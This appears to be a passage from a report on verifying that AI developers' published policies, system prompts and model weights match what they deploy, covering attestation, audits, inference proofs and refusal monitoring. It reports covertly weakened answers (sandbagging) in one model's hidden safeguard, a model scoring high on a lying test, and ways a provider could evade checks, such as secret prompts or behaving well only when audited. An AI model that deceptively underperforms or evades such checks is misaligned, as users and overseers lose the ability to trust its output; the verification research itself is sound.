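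They sent 58 letters, covering 87 per cent of the trials. The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the primary outcomes, the ones that matter most, and 55 per cent of the secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying they were new.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters:

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
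| *BMJ* | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |

Editors at three medical journals each had a reason to think that checking trial reports was someone else's job. In an exchange that Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues posted online, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected a letter because "Any interested reader can compare" the paper with the registration and the protocol. That was true, but each comparison took the team one to seven hours. *JAMA*'s editors thought inaccurate registrations were more a matter for the people who ran the registries. *The Lancet*'s editors mostly left the trials' authors to reply.

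Editors at *Annals* also objected to the project itself, writing that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship", since a trial's first plan may turn out to be wrong. That is a good argument for allowing changes, but Goldacre and colleagues had objected only to undeclared ones. They posted all their data for anyone to challenge and learned of only two errors among 756 reported discrepancies. The sample was small, though, and reporting varied widely between journals. The *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly reported 27 of its 28 primary outcomes.

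A later study, *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023), shows why a record's full history matters. It used two registries that keep every past version of an entry to examine a random sample of 292 trials at German university hospitals. In 161 of them, a primary outcome had changed at some point, and only two of those 161 disclosed this in the published paper. In 41 trials, the paper matched the latest registry entry, and only older versions showed that the researchers had changed the outcome after the trial began. A reader who compares a company's conduct only with its current safety framework could miss a revision in the same way.

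Checking AI policies would take far less work than checking medical trials. If comparing two versions of a policy took as long as one of COMPare's checks, the 120 or so entries that twelve developers might log in a year would take between 120 and 840 hours. One paid reviewer could do that in about half a working year at most.

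## Showing that the committed text is the one in use

Even a log with honest witnesses and diligent monitors cannot show that a developer's servers use the published system prompt. A developer could log one prompt and load another, and every inclusion and consistency proof would still pass.

A developer could close this gap with hardware that signs a statement of which software and files a server has loaded. Or it could prove mathematically that an answer came from the model and prompt it had committed to. Both methods work only for files that a computer processes when it answers a request, such as system prompts and model weights. They can't show which safety framework the developer's staff are following or which model spec the developer trained on.

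### Remote attestation, from start-up to a checked connection

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read or alter. Remote attestation is a statement, signed by that hardware, of which software is running inside. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which the company last revised on 20 October 2026, sets out the process for a service that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages:

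1. When a server starts, a small security processor inside its AMD chip hashes the first software to load, including the firmware and the core of the operating system. The result is the launch digest.
2. That first software contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the file system against it. The launch digest therefore fixes the main file system too.
3. Programs in the main file system load everything else, including the application, the AI model and the system prompt. They accept each item only with a signed statement that its hash is in an outside log. They also check a similar attestation from the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model.
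4. A user's app connects and sends a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce. The server creates a new pair of keys for the connection.
5. The security processor signs a report, using a key unique to that chip and its firmware version.
6. The app checks the report and sends the user's data only if every check succeeds.

In simplified form, the report is

report = Sign(D || H(pk) || H(b))

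where D is the launch digest, pk is the server's new public key, H is a hash function, and b is a bundle containing the nonce, the chip's certificates and the signed statements from the log. The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old report. Including pk stops it from forwarding a genuine report from one machine while a different machine reads the messages, because only the attested machine has the matching private key.

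The app traces the signature back to AMD's root key, which is built into the app. It also checks that D is in the log and that no log statement has expired or been revoked. It does not need the system prompt itself. If software with digest D refuses unlogged prompts, a server running that software must have loaded a logged prompt.

That conclusion depends on someone having examined the software. A dishonest developer could write a program that loads the logged prompt and then adds a secret paragraph. The program would still have a valid digest, and the developer could log it like any other. Outsiders can use attestation to identify exactly which program to inspect, but they still have to check it for such additions.

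### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024, mainly to protect users' privacy when AI requests are too complex for an iPhone or Mac to handle alone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a user's device encrypts each request so that only the servers it selects can read it, and that it selects only servers whose attested software matches a release in a public, append-only log. A server running unlogged software therefore receives no requests it can read, similar to how Chrome blocks websites whose certificates are not logged.

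Apple promised to publish the software image behind each log entry within 90 days, or sooner if a relevant update came out first. Devices may therefore trust software for weeks before outsiders can examine it. But the log entry commits Apple to that software in the meantime, so Apple can't run one version and later give researchers a different one. Apple also promised researchers a simulated server that runs on a Mac, and some of the security-critical source code.

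Inspection does turn up faults. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a flaw in how PCC handles file paths, which Apple had paid Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding. According to Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026), Selmanaj exploited a faulty check during a server's start-up to write files with the highest system privileges, then diverted data linked to users' AI requests. Attestation does not reveal such a flaw if it is in the published software, because the software still matches its log entry.

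In 2026 Apple extended PCC to servers it doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how its most demanding AI features now run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, with a Google security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices trust, and it keeps its own append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the fleet. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent manufacturers. InfoQ (2026) points out that an attacker who compromised only Intel, NVIDIA or Google therefore could not break the attestation chain. Apple started without the full set of protections and said it would add the rest gradually over a summer preview.

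Splitting the roles this way would be useful for checking prompts, because a developer that ran its models on another company's machines would find it harder to forge attestations than one that owned the machines. A privacy system mainly has to guard against a rogue employee or an intruder, but a check on whether a developer uses its published prompt has to guard against the developer itself, which may have the servers in its own building and years to tamper with them.

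### WhatsApp's logged prompts

The closest known precedent for a checked prompt is in WhatsApp. In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, an optional way to use AI on private messages, for example to summarise unread ones, without letting Meta read them (Meta, 2025). The security firm NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing the summary feature. Its *Public Report* (2025) states that Cloudflare, which also co-signs WhatsApp's key directory, keeps logs of signed items that include "hashes of LLM [large language model] prompts".

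Meta sorts the logged items into five types:

| Type of item | Who can examine the item itself |
|---|---|
| Software that runs on the servers | Eligible researchers |
| Lists of revoked items | Eligible researchers |
| Identities of authorised machines | Eligible researchers |
| AI models | Meta only |
| System prompts | Meta only |

Anyone can ask Cloudflare for the latest log entries and their submission times, so an outsider can learn when Meta has submitted a new prompt, but not what it contains. If Meta later published an old prompt, readers could check it against the hash. Meta therefore already has most of what it would need to commit to its prompts for this service, although it set up the log to protect users' messages and has not promised to reveal the prompts.

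Log entries also expire. Entries for the base software, which Meta updates weekly, last for weeks, and entries for AI models last for months. Meta can withdraw an item early through a separate revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. Each signature on the list is valid for 24 hours. Such rules would help against accidents like the one in July 2025, when xAI mistakenly gave Grok outdated instructions. If those instructions had been a separate logged prompt whose entry had expired, users' apps would have rejected any server that loaded them.

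Users can record their own evidence by turning on a reporting feature, which lets the app export the attestation for each request, along with Cloudflare's signature, its time and its position in a numbered sequence. The report also includes hashes of some shared data that the server loaded, such as a list of trending topics. Meta logs that list separately from the prompts, which is a useful precaution because a developer could otherwise leave its prompt unchanged and put new instructions in another file that the model reads.

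The log is weaker than the ones that witnesses co-sign. Meta says in a footnote that it is not based on a Merkle tree and is "a simple log maintained by a third party". Cloudflare signs each entry with a timestamp and an increasing number, so users rely on Cloudflare to honestly keep a single list and remove nothing from it. In 2025 Meta told auditors that future versions would replace this trust with cryptographic checks, but the October 2026 white paper still describes the simple log.

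### What the auditors found

Two firms reviewed Private Processing before its launch, and their findings show how an attested system can go wrong. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a review for the security firm Trail of Bits, lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. Meta resolved 16 fully and four partly, and left eight unresolved that the auditors considered minor.

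Each server checked its private items, which include prompts, against their log entries, but it started even if the check failed, and users had no way to tell. This would have largely defeated the purpose of logging prompts. When the auditors altered an item so that it no longer matched its logged hash, the server printed an error and continued. Meta fixed this, and a server with a mismatched item now does not start.

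The app also did not check which of Meta's several logs, known as namespaces, an entry came from. An insider could have registered malicious software in a test log that nobody watched, and users' apps would have accepted it. Meta fixed the most serious part of the problem by giving the app a list of trusted namespaces. A developer that logged prompts would need the same restriction, because monitors can't catch a prompt in a log they don't know about.

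Servers also loaded some configuration data after the hardware had taken its measurement, so an insider could have used that data to run extra code without changing the attestation. Meta now restricts what the configuration can contain. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that developers must either measure everything a server loads or treat it as hostile.

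A more basic problem, which Meta has only partly fixed, is that outsiders can inspect the finished software but can't rebuild an identical file from public source code. Source code is far easier to read than finished software, and if outsiders could reproduce the file, they would know that the code they had read was the code on the servers. Meta has since based more of the system on open-source software and tightened its internal controls, but in April 2026 Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as challenging.

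The auditors also found that the hashes of private items did not preserve the structure of the files, so two different arrangements of the same contents could, in principle, share a hash. This would be a defect in a commitment. The audit's summary lists the issue as resolved by Meta, but the detailed results list it as unresolved and include Meta's argument that private items cannot run code. That argument is relevant to users' privacy, but it would not reassure someone who wanted to know which prompt Meta had used.

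In NCC Group's full review, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) wrote that users must still trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in parts that are not open source, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or with Fastly, the company that relays users' requests. The guarantees also depend mainly on AMD's and NVIDIA's security features, which the reviewers called fairly new, with "imperfect track records".

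Anyone who extracted the signing key from a single AMD chip could forge a report that the chip was running any software they chose. Researchers have extracted keys from chips with older firmware, and AMD does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks. Meta now logs the identity of each chip it authorises, so outsiders can look for chips whose keys are known to have leaked, but they can't confirm that the other chips are intact. Apple photographs server components in high resolution at the factory, has an outside observer monitor server checks at the data centre, and has commissioned an independent audit of its controls over how it prepares the servers. A chip maker that secretly helped the developer could defeat all of these measures.

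### Attesting the prompt of a public chatbot

Chan proposes that developers use the same kind of attestation to show that a chatbot's published system prompt is the one in production. A developer could state in its safety framework that it intends to do this before it has built the system. This would be simpler than WhatsApp's arrangement in one way, because the prompt would be public and anyone could hash it and compare the result with the hash in the attestation.

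However, production prompts change from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's prompts for its Claude apps give the current date, so a hash of the complete text would change every day. The developer could instead log a template with a marked blank for the date and have the attested software fill it in. Outsiders would need to check how the software filled the blank, because otherwise the developer could insert any text there.

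Attestation also covers only the server at the other end of a particular connection. A developer could use the committed text on a few servers for people who ask for attestations and send everyone else to unattested servers. Apple's devices and WhatsApp's app prevent this by using only servers that pass the check. A chatbot on a website would need a similar check for every user, perhaps in a browser extension, preferably one the developer did not write.

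Chan warns that attestation might slow the service down, and adds that a developer might accept a costly measure only if it knew others were doing the same. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, cite a slowdown of about 20 per cent on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. They also note that only certain NVIDIA GPUs support this kind of protection, so a company that runs its models on other chips, such as Google's TPUs, might have to redesign much of its infrastructure. Apple and Meta accepted such drawbacks to offer a privacy feature they could advertise. Few users are likely to choose a chatbot because its prompt is attested, so developers would have a weaker commercial reason to adopt attestation for this purpose.

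### Proving the computation

The alternative is to check the calculation instead of the machine. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a given answer came from those weights without revealing them. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the maker of the chip that produced the answer.

Such proofs take a lot of computation, and rounding makes them harder. GPUs round numbers as they calculate, so the result depends on the order of the steps. For example, suppose a machine keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, adds the second 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs do billions of such sums in varying orders, so an honest server may not reproduce its own results exactly. A tiny difference can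 change one token (the word or part of a word that the model produces at each step), and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Earlier systems avoided numerical differences by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, but their proofs then apply to the converted model rather than the one that answered the user. Two designs from 2026 instead accept small differences, and each needs a limit on how far results can differ before the computation is no longer considered honest.

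### Random audits with IMMACULATE

Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE to catch companies that charge for one AI model and quietly run a cheaper one. The company publishes a hash of the model it claims to use. With each answer, it also returns a commitment to the scores from which the model chose each token. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and asks for proof only after receiving the answers.

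To produce the proof, the company runs the committed model again at full precision, forcing it to choose the same tokens as before so that the two runs don't diverge. The company then measures how far the new scores are from the recorded ones at each step. If the company was honest, almost all the distances are tiny.

In tests on Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 per cent of steps when the server was honest, 1.7 per cent when it used less precise arithmetic, and 11 per cent when it substituted a model with 8 billion weights. To avoid accusing honest companies, Guo and colleagues set the threshold for a suspicious answer so high that it catches only some of the bad ones. They saw no false alarms in thousands of requests and extrapolated a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000.

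Because cheating saves a useful amount of money only if a company does it often, a small number of audits is enough. If the company cheats on a share α of requests and an audit detects a bad answer with probability p, the number of audits needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching it is

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − αp)

With α = 10 per cent and p = 1 per cent, N is about 3,000. In practice, Guo and colleagues would run 3,000 audits a day and reject a company after four suspicious answers in one day. A company cheating on 10 per cent of requests would then have at least a 30 per cent chance of rejection each day, and at most about a 1 in 44,000 chance of avoiding rejection for 30 days.

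These assumptions fit overcharging better than silent prompt changes. A developer might use a secret prompt only for questions about one politician, or for users in one country. If that affected one request in 10,000, with the other figures unchanged, N would rise to about 3 million. The auditor could improve its odds by asking about sensitive topics, but it would have to guess which ones. Guo and colleagues did not test changed prompts. A different prompt would probably shift the scores, but one altered sentence might barely change them in most conversations.

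The auditor must also be honest and must look like an ordinary customer, or the company could behave well only during audits. Anonymous relays like those Apple and Meta use to hide their users' identities could help disguise the auditor. The design is meant to avoid special GPUs, but the prototype produced its proofs inside an Intel TEE, so for now it still relies on a chip maker for the small share of requests it audits.

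### Committing to hidden prompts with FlashProve-Next

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, goes further and includes the prompt in the commitment. The provider publishes a single value,

model_id = H(s || W || R || C)

where s is a random salt, W and R are commitments to two forms of the weights, and C is a commitment to the settings that change more often, including hidden prompts. When the provider changes a prompt, it computes a new C and reuses W and R. The model_id changes, so everyone can see that something is different. They can't tell what, however, because C also covers other settings, such as a secret key used in choosing tokens. A developer that replaced this key every week could hide a prompt change among the routine updates.

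The model answers requests as usual while the system records its intermediate results. Afterwards, the provider commits to the record and proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct to within published rounding limits. In the standard mode, a hash of the record determines which pieces to prove, so the provider can't choose convenient ones. Anyone with the model_id, the request, the answer and the proof can check the result on an ordinary computer.

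By default, Song guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation, or half of the generated tokens, breaks the rules. The system takes 105 samples from each of three pools. If half the items in a pool are bad, the chance that all 105 samples miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of avoiding detection. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth would take 2,073 samples in all instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as many.

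In Song's system, every proof opens the committed prompt and checks it. This shows that the provider holds a record consistent with that prompt, but the provider can create the record after the answer. It could generate an answer with a secret prompt and then run the committed prompt over the same words. The check therefore does not rule out a hidden prompt, although Song treats it as doing so. Any token that the committed prompt would not have produced counts as a violation, but the guarantee applies only once violations reach half of the tokens. Song acknowledges that the system may miss small changes to the output. Changing a few words can reverse an answer's conclusion, so a user worried about a slanted prompt would want a far stricter threshold than one worried about paying for the wrong model.

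| | IMMACULATE | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment covers | Model weights | Weights, number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens |
| Who checks | A trusted auditor, on random requests | Anyone, on any answer that comes with a proof |
| Guarantee | Very likely detection within a month if a company cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests | Near-certain detection if at least half of the computation or tokens break the rules, by default |
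| Largest model tested | 70 billion parameters | 0.6 billion for a full proof; 4 billion and 30 billion in part |
| Cost | Up to 1 per cent of capacity, plus audited requests that take 400 to 900 times as long | 450 seconds of GPU time to prove one answer; 10 milliseconds to check it |
| Relies on | An honest, unrecognised auditor, numerical thresholds and, in the prototype, Intel's hardware | Cryptographic assumptions and published rounding limits |

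FlashProve-Next needs no trusted chip maker or auditor, but it is much further from everyday use. The model in the full test has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Llama 3 70B. The 450-second proof also used a mode with a weaker guarantee, which takes its random choices from an outside source and gives a dishonest provider about a one in a million chance of cheating successfully. Song has checked large parts of the mathematics by computer, but has not yet completed the argument that the fast version of the prover reveals nothing about the hidden data. The system also needs about 64 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 4.5 terabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters.

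A developer could publish a model_id and provide proofs only when users or auditors asked for them after receiving an answer, as in IMMACULATE. This would take much less computation than proving every answer, but each proof for a leading model would still be a large computation.

### Tang's proposal to check later

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a scheme that puts off the hardest check until secrecy matters less. Tang's concern was that nobody outside a company can confirm that the model in its published safety tests is the one that customers use, or that "Model 4.5" is the same today as it will be tomorrow. The scheme has three steps:

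1. The developer includes a hash of each deployed version in the model's name, and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. It runs its published safety tests inside a TEE, which records the complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs, and signs an attestation.
3. It deposits an identical copy of the deployed system with a third party, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance. Release might come, for example, once publicly available models are at least as capable in every area of risk that the developer tracks.

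After the release, anyone with enough computing power could hash the system, rerun the tests and compare the results. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular answers.

If replaying a request reproduced the original answer exactly, the check would not need numerical tolerances. Guo and colleagues consider this infeasible on today's systems because of the rounding problem. A developer would need software that always did its arithmetic in the same order, on hardware that rounded the results in the same way. The third party would also have to protect a very valuable file from theft, possibly for years, and a user harmed by a secret change might wait as long for proof.

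Prompts would suit delayed release much better than weights do. A prompt is short, costs almost nothing to store and usually stops being sensitive soon after the developer replaces it. A developer wanting to keep its current prompt private could log a salted hash, attest that its servers had loaded the matching text, and publish the text and salt 90 days later, which is also the limit in Apple's schedule for releasing PCC software.

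## What a fixed text leaves open about behaviour

Even if a developer logs every version of its model spec, safety framework and system prompt, and proves that its servers load the logged prompt, its conduct could still change while those texts stay the same. The developer could add controls around the model that the texts don't mention, interpret an existing rule differently, or train a new model on the same spec and get a different result.

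### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra safeguards, to the public. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's tests and protections, describes classifiers that flag requests on risky topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flagged a request in the Claude apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

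The original card set a different rule for "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the passage on a blog the next day. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. It named three possible methods:

- prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives;
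- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The company worried about speeding up rivals whose safeguards might be too weak for the systems they were building. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

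The safeguard seemed to contradict Claude's constitution. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, a short article from the research organisation Forethought, quotes the line that Claude should help "to the best of its ability" or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can.

Forethought reasonably calls the conflict plausible. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) traces most foreseeable failures of AI models to their values, knowledge or wisdom, and its line about sandbagging governs Claude's behaviour. Here Anthropic's software weakened the answers, so one could argue that Claude had broken no rule. But a user who received a worse answer without warning would be just as misled whether Claude or the software had weakened it.

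Critics objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Others objected only to the secrecy. According to the online commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this kind of work but made a serious mistake by hiding the restriction.

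Anthropic apologised and reversed the decision within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced its explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard would have taken longer to make robust, because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard could be aimed more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

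Fable therefore handled the same kind of request in two different ways within days. Anthropic could make this change without altering the constitution or the underlying model, so the hashes of both would have stayed the same. Outsiders learned of the hidden safeguard only because Anthropic disclosed it.

On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded this in a changelog at the front. There, Anthropic says that the card used to describe an "initial version" of the safeguard, but not that this version was invisible to users. Anyone who wants the original sentences needs an old copy of the card or a quotation like Willison's, so system cards belong in a policy log too.

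### A spec for the whole system

Forethought concludes that rules for training a model are not enough, because a company can quickly alter the model's answers after training and just as quickly change them back. It could also alter them only for a few people, such as the members of one political party, which would make the change very hard for anyone else to notice. Governments might then press companies to make such changes for them, as some have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain posts.

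Forethought suggests that developers pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind and prominently announce any disclosed ones. They could also declare that the model spec applies equally to every deployment, or publish a "system spec" describing how the whole system behaves. Employees would then have a clear standard for reporting violations. Forethought admits such pledges offer fairly weak protection, and expects outside verification to follow.

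A developer could log the system spec like any other document, but that would only fix its promise. To fix the system itself, it would need to hash every part that can affect an answer:

| Part of the system | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights, including small add-on sets, and steering vectors | Make the model worse at one subject |
| Prompt templates and rules for rewriting requests | Add an instruction for certain users |
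| Classifiers and their thresholds | Treat more requests as dangerous |
| Routing rules | Send some accounts or countries to a weaker model |
| Output filters and settings for choosing tokens | Remove or alter part of an answer |
| The program that connects these parts | Add a step that none of the other files contains |

The developer could list these hashes in one file and log a new version whenever a part changed. If Anthropic had done this for Fable, outsiders could have seen in June that the safeguards had changed and the weights had not.

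They still could not have told what the change did, because the developer would probably log only a salted hash of the classifier to avoid helping people evade it. Classifiers also change often, so a monitor would soon see many unexplained updates. An auditor with access to the files could check each update against a promise in the written system spec, such as "we never weaken an answer without telling the user".

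The list could also be incomplete, since a developer that wanted to hide a steering vector could leave it out. Attestation would expose this only if outsiders had also inspected the attested program.

### How a company reads its own rules

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company classed as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Gallagher, of the Midas Project, argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

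In its defence, OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both examined the wording and concluded it was not ambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Under its reading of the framework, the safeguards therefore depended on a finding it could not reliably make. A hash of the framework would not have helped, since nobody disputed the wording.

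A log could help a little more if companies also recorded how they interpret the text. If OpenAI had logged its reading before it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could still have called the reading wrong, but they would have known that the company did not devise it to clear a finished model. That suspicion is reasonable because a strict reading can hurt the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

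Numerical rules also leave room for interpretation. In August 2025, xAI wrote in its framework that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher counters that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent, just within the limit.

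The number in xAI's rule was clear, but the argument was about which models the rule covered. A developer that committed to a secret threshold, like the biology threshold in the earlier example, would therefore also need to commit to the list of models it applied to, the test version and the test settings.

Commitments would have been more useful in a dispute about Google. The company's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week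 later, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the newer model. A public commitment to the weights, with proof of which weights were running, could have settled which model Deep Think used, though people would still have had to decide what counts as a "material increase".

### The same spec can produce different models

Anthropic uses its constitution to help train future versions of Claude and wrote it partly for that purpose. But the text does not determine how much training material to produce from it, what else to include or how to reward the model, and these choices affect how the model behaves. In one experiment, Anthropic reduced bad behaviour on the kind of test it was training for but saw no improvement on separate audits. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably brought broader improvements, although neither resembled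 the tests. Examples of good behaviour alone were often not enough, and Claude did better when it also learned to explain why some actions were better than others.

Finished models also behave differently under the same rule. Anthropic's rule is that Claude should never deny being an AI, even when a business gives it a human persona. In one test, Anthropic firmly told models to stay in character while simulated users probed indirectly, for example by asking to meet in person. Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that it was an AI in 71 per cent of cases, Mythos 5 in 58 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 48 per cent. A model that failed to disclose this did not necessarily deny it.

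Anthropic also tests adherence to the constitution as a whole. For Mythos 5, it picked 40 areas where the constitution requires different behaviour from what an ordinary well-behaved model would do. Another Claude model then held about 1,000 conversations designed to force a choice between the two. Claude Opus 4.7 scored each conversation on 15 measures, such as honesty and respect for human oversight, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for full alignment. Mythos 5 was the best, or statistically tied for best, of five Claude models on every measure.

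Anthropic warns that the judge may favour models that reason as it does, that the conversations are artificial and that the measures do not cover the whole constitution. The test also used Mythos 5 without Fable's safeguards, so it could not have detected the weakened answers. Anthropic ran about 440 smaller investigations for each model with safeguards on, but it was looking for misuse.

### Evidence that a model follows its spec

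Chan divides the evidence outsiders need into two kinds. Behavioural evidence comes from using the model, testing it and reading incident reports. Process evidence describes what the developer does to make the model follow the spec, and whether it really does so.

Users may not realise that a model has manipulated them, and ordinary tests may miss problems that appear only in extremely long conversations. Developers also leave some rules untested. Chan gives the example of GPT-5.3-Codex, whose system card does not clearly include a test of whether the model stops to ask for clarification or approval when it should. Even when a violation becomes public, it can be hard to tell whether it was a one-off or part of a pattern.

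Chan wants developers to report a test for every behaviour in the spec or explain why there isn't one. They should keep measuring after release, since people use models in ways testers did not expect, and publish a list of significant violations. They should also set a target level of adherence, and could put a named employee in charge and say when staff may report serious violations.

A developer could record its list of tests in a policy log before running them, much as medical researchers register the outcomes a trial will measure. Readers could then see whether the developer had dropped the tests with poor results.

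But the results may be hard to interpret. Chan doubts that a difference between 95 and 98 per cent adherence would always mean much, and a low score may only show that a behaviour is hard to teach. Developers could misreport their results, or write vaguer specs to make adherence look better. They are also unlikely to publish a spec that admits to something objectionable, such as a model's secret loyalty to its maker, so good adherence would not rule out such a trait. Even cryptographic proof of a test result has limits. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed in July that a model can pass a certified audit on known data and still behave very differently on fresh data.

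### Repeating the same test for months

Outsiders can look for changes in a model's behaviour without any documents from the developer by giving it the same requests repeatedly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025) built a system called AI Watchman that tracks refusals this way, and its results appear on a public website.

The study started with 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 that Chinese websites heavily censor. It matched these to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. About every two weeks, the study's system sends each page to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to a DeepSeek model from China, with the instruction "repeat after me". It also sends DeepSeek a Chinese translation. The system counts a reply as a refusal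 if it contains an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat". Each week it also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate program that flags harmful text.

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less, so the system could detect at least one change that was known to be real. It also found changes that OpenAI had not announced:

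- Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such rise.
- In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent. GPT-4.1's reached 30 per cent shortly afterwards.

These percentages come from at most ten pages per topic, so the increase for Israel represents no more than four pages. The increase for GPT-5 came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Models also give different answers to the same request by chance. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 173 pages in some rounds but repeated them in others.

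Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by sending several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. The researchers concluded that refusals had probably increased. The repeats make it unlikely that the September refusals were due to chance, but nobody had run the same test in August for comparison.

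The cause of the shift is unknown. Dai and colleagues raise a possible connection to a bill against abortion medication that Texas legislators passed on 3 September, but they had no evidence for it. OpenAI might have changed a policy, or the shift might have been a side effect of another update. The models' explanations were unreliable. GPT-4.1 gave length as one reason for refusing to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

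AI Watchman looks for refusals, so it would have missed Fable's hidden safeguard, which weakened answers instead of refusing. Dai and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan and it instead wrote that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman does not count such replies as refusals. To catch weakened answers, a monitor would have to set difficult tasks on many subjects, grade the results and look for drops in quality on particular subjects. For a safeguard that affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, it would also have to guess which subjects to test.

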